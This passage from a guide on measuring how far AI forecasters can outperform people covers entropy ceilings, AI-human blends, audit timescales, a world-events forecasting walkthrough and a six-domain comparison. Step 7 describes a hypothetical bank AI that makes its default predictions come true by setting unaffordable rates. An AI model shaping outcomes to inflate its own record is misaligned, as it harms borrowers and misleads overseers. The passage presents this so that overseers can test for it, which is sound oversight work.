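The original method estimates entropy from how well a record of movements compresses, which depends on finding repeated stretches. Most of the stretches it finds are only one or two places long, so it misses patterns that span weeks or months. It therefore overestimates the uncertainty and sets the ceiling too low. Markov chains miss the same patterns, which is why the estimated ceiling and the plateau agreed.

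To guard against this, a team should use several estimators and several types of model that rest on different assumptions. It should also be wary of an estimator when the main evidence for it is that it matches current models. Xu and colleagues compared estimators on four sets of movement data, and the best one came within about 2 points, on average, of the top score among the algorithms they tried. They take this as evidence that it tracks the true limit, but the earlier limit had also matched the best models at the time.

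A plateau can also come from the data. Adding the time or the type of place to the inputs of one of Xu and colleagues' models raised its accuracy in New York from 36% to between 39% and 40%.

### Step 6: Combine the AI with the best people

The team can next blend the AI's forecasts with those of the best people, for example by averaging the probabilities. If the blend is more accurate than either alone on new cases, by more than luck would explain, both had room to improve. This is the only step that can prove this without an estimate of the ceiling. The team must fix the weights in advance, because if it tries many blends, one will usually win by chance.

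The proof applies to the two sides' combined information. If a doctor has examined the patient and the AI has read the records, each may be doing as well as possible with the information it has, and the blend may win because it uses both. Giving each side the other's information would distinguish missing information from a lack of skill.

A blend that doesn't win proves very little. The AI may have copied the people, or both may be making the same mistakes.

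### Step 7: Check influence, speed and rare errors

The last step is to check practical matters that affect whether an overseer can use the results. One is whether the AI can influence the outcome, because its record may then make it look more accurate than it is. For example, a bank's AI that predicts default and also sets the interest rate can make its prediction come true by charging more than the borrower can pay. The team can test for this by withholding the AI's advice in randomly chosen cases and comparing the outcomes with those of the other cases.

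The team should also work out how long an audit would take. Noticing a drop in accuracy from 70% to 68% requires 8,400 outcomes. A lender that makes 1,000 one-month loans every month would collect them in less than ten months, while a foreign ministry that makes 100 five-year forecasts a year would need almost 90 years.

Rare, disastrous errors need a separate count. If an AI has made no such errors in n independent cases, its true rate of them could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A clean record over 300 cases is consistent with a true rate of one disastrous error per 100 cases.

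### Forecasting world events, step by step

Forecasting has enough evidence to show how the procedure works on a real domain.

1. **Task.** The AI gives probabilities for political and economic events over the next few months, using public information. The overseers are a team like the Metaculus Pros, with three days per question and ordinary search tools. The measure is the Brier score.
2. **Ceiling.** In the 57 market questions that Dominus analyzed, the superforecasters' median scored 0.083, so the floor for those questions is probably no higher than that. It could be far lower.
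3. **People.** The Pros at Metaculus meet the standard in step 3 better than ForecastBench's superforecasters, whose forecasts date from 2024.
4. **Share achieved.** Always answering 50% scores 0.25. From that baseline, superforecasters achieved between 67% of the possible improvement (if the floor is zero) and 100% (if it is 0.083). The market price scored 0.100, and from that baseline the range is 17% to 100%.
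5. **Levelling off.** The bots have only recently drawn level with the Pros, so it is too early to tell whether they will stop there.
6. **Combination.** Bridgewater's blend of AI forecasts and market prices showed that there was room above the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting group Vaticinus Research, finds that language models add almost nothing to a market price and superforecasters add much more. It has only one round of human forecasts to go on. Averaging the Pros' and bots' forecasts on their shared questions would be a more direct test.
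7. **Practical matters.** Influence on the outcome is rarely a problem, and most answers arrive within months. But one season can easily miss a small gap, and wars are too rare to score separately.

None of this shows that people or AI are near the ceiling, so an organization that relies on the current small gap between them should repeat steps 5 and 6 every season.

### Six domains compared

The table applies the same questions to tasks discussed earlier. The verdicts are provisional, and each covers only the people and inputs that researchers have tested.

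| Domain | Evidence on the ceiling | Where people stand | Speed and cost of checking | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World events, months ahead | Floor unknown; a blend beat market prices | Best teams about level with the best AI | Months; wars too rare to score | Small gap now, which may grow |
| New arrest within two years | Not measured; two facts predict about as well as 137 | Close to software in accuracy, worse at ranking people by risk | Two years; no outcome for people in jail | Small gap under easy conditions; slow to audit |
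| Hurricane paths, days ahead | Old two-week limit on weather forecasts now in doubt | Official forecasts up to 30% behind AI | Days; cheap | Clear room above people; easy to audit |
| Diagnosis | At least 83% on very hard cases | General physicians at 36%; specialists untested | Often days, if another test can settle it | Much room above generalists |
| Persuasion against self-interest | None | Ordinary people behind a 2024 model in a quiz; trained persuaders untested | Quick for small stakes; unethical for large ones | Unknown |
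| Choosing AI safety research | Only for predicting raters' opinions | Researchers agreed on 53% of pairs before discussion | Months or years of experiments | Unknown until projects produce results |

Some of these gaps in the evidence would be fairly easy to fill. Researchers could give specialists the diagnostic cases that generalists attempted, or have professional negotiators take the persuaders' role in the quiz. For predicting new arrests, they could combine people's predictions with the software's on cases both have already judged, without waiting another two years for the outcomes.
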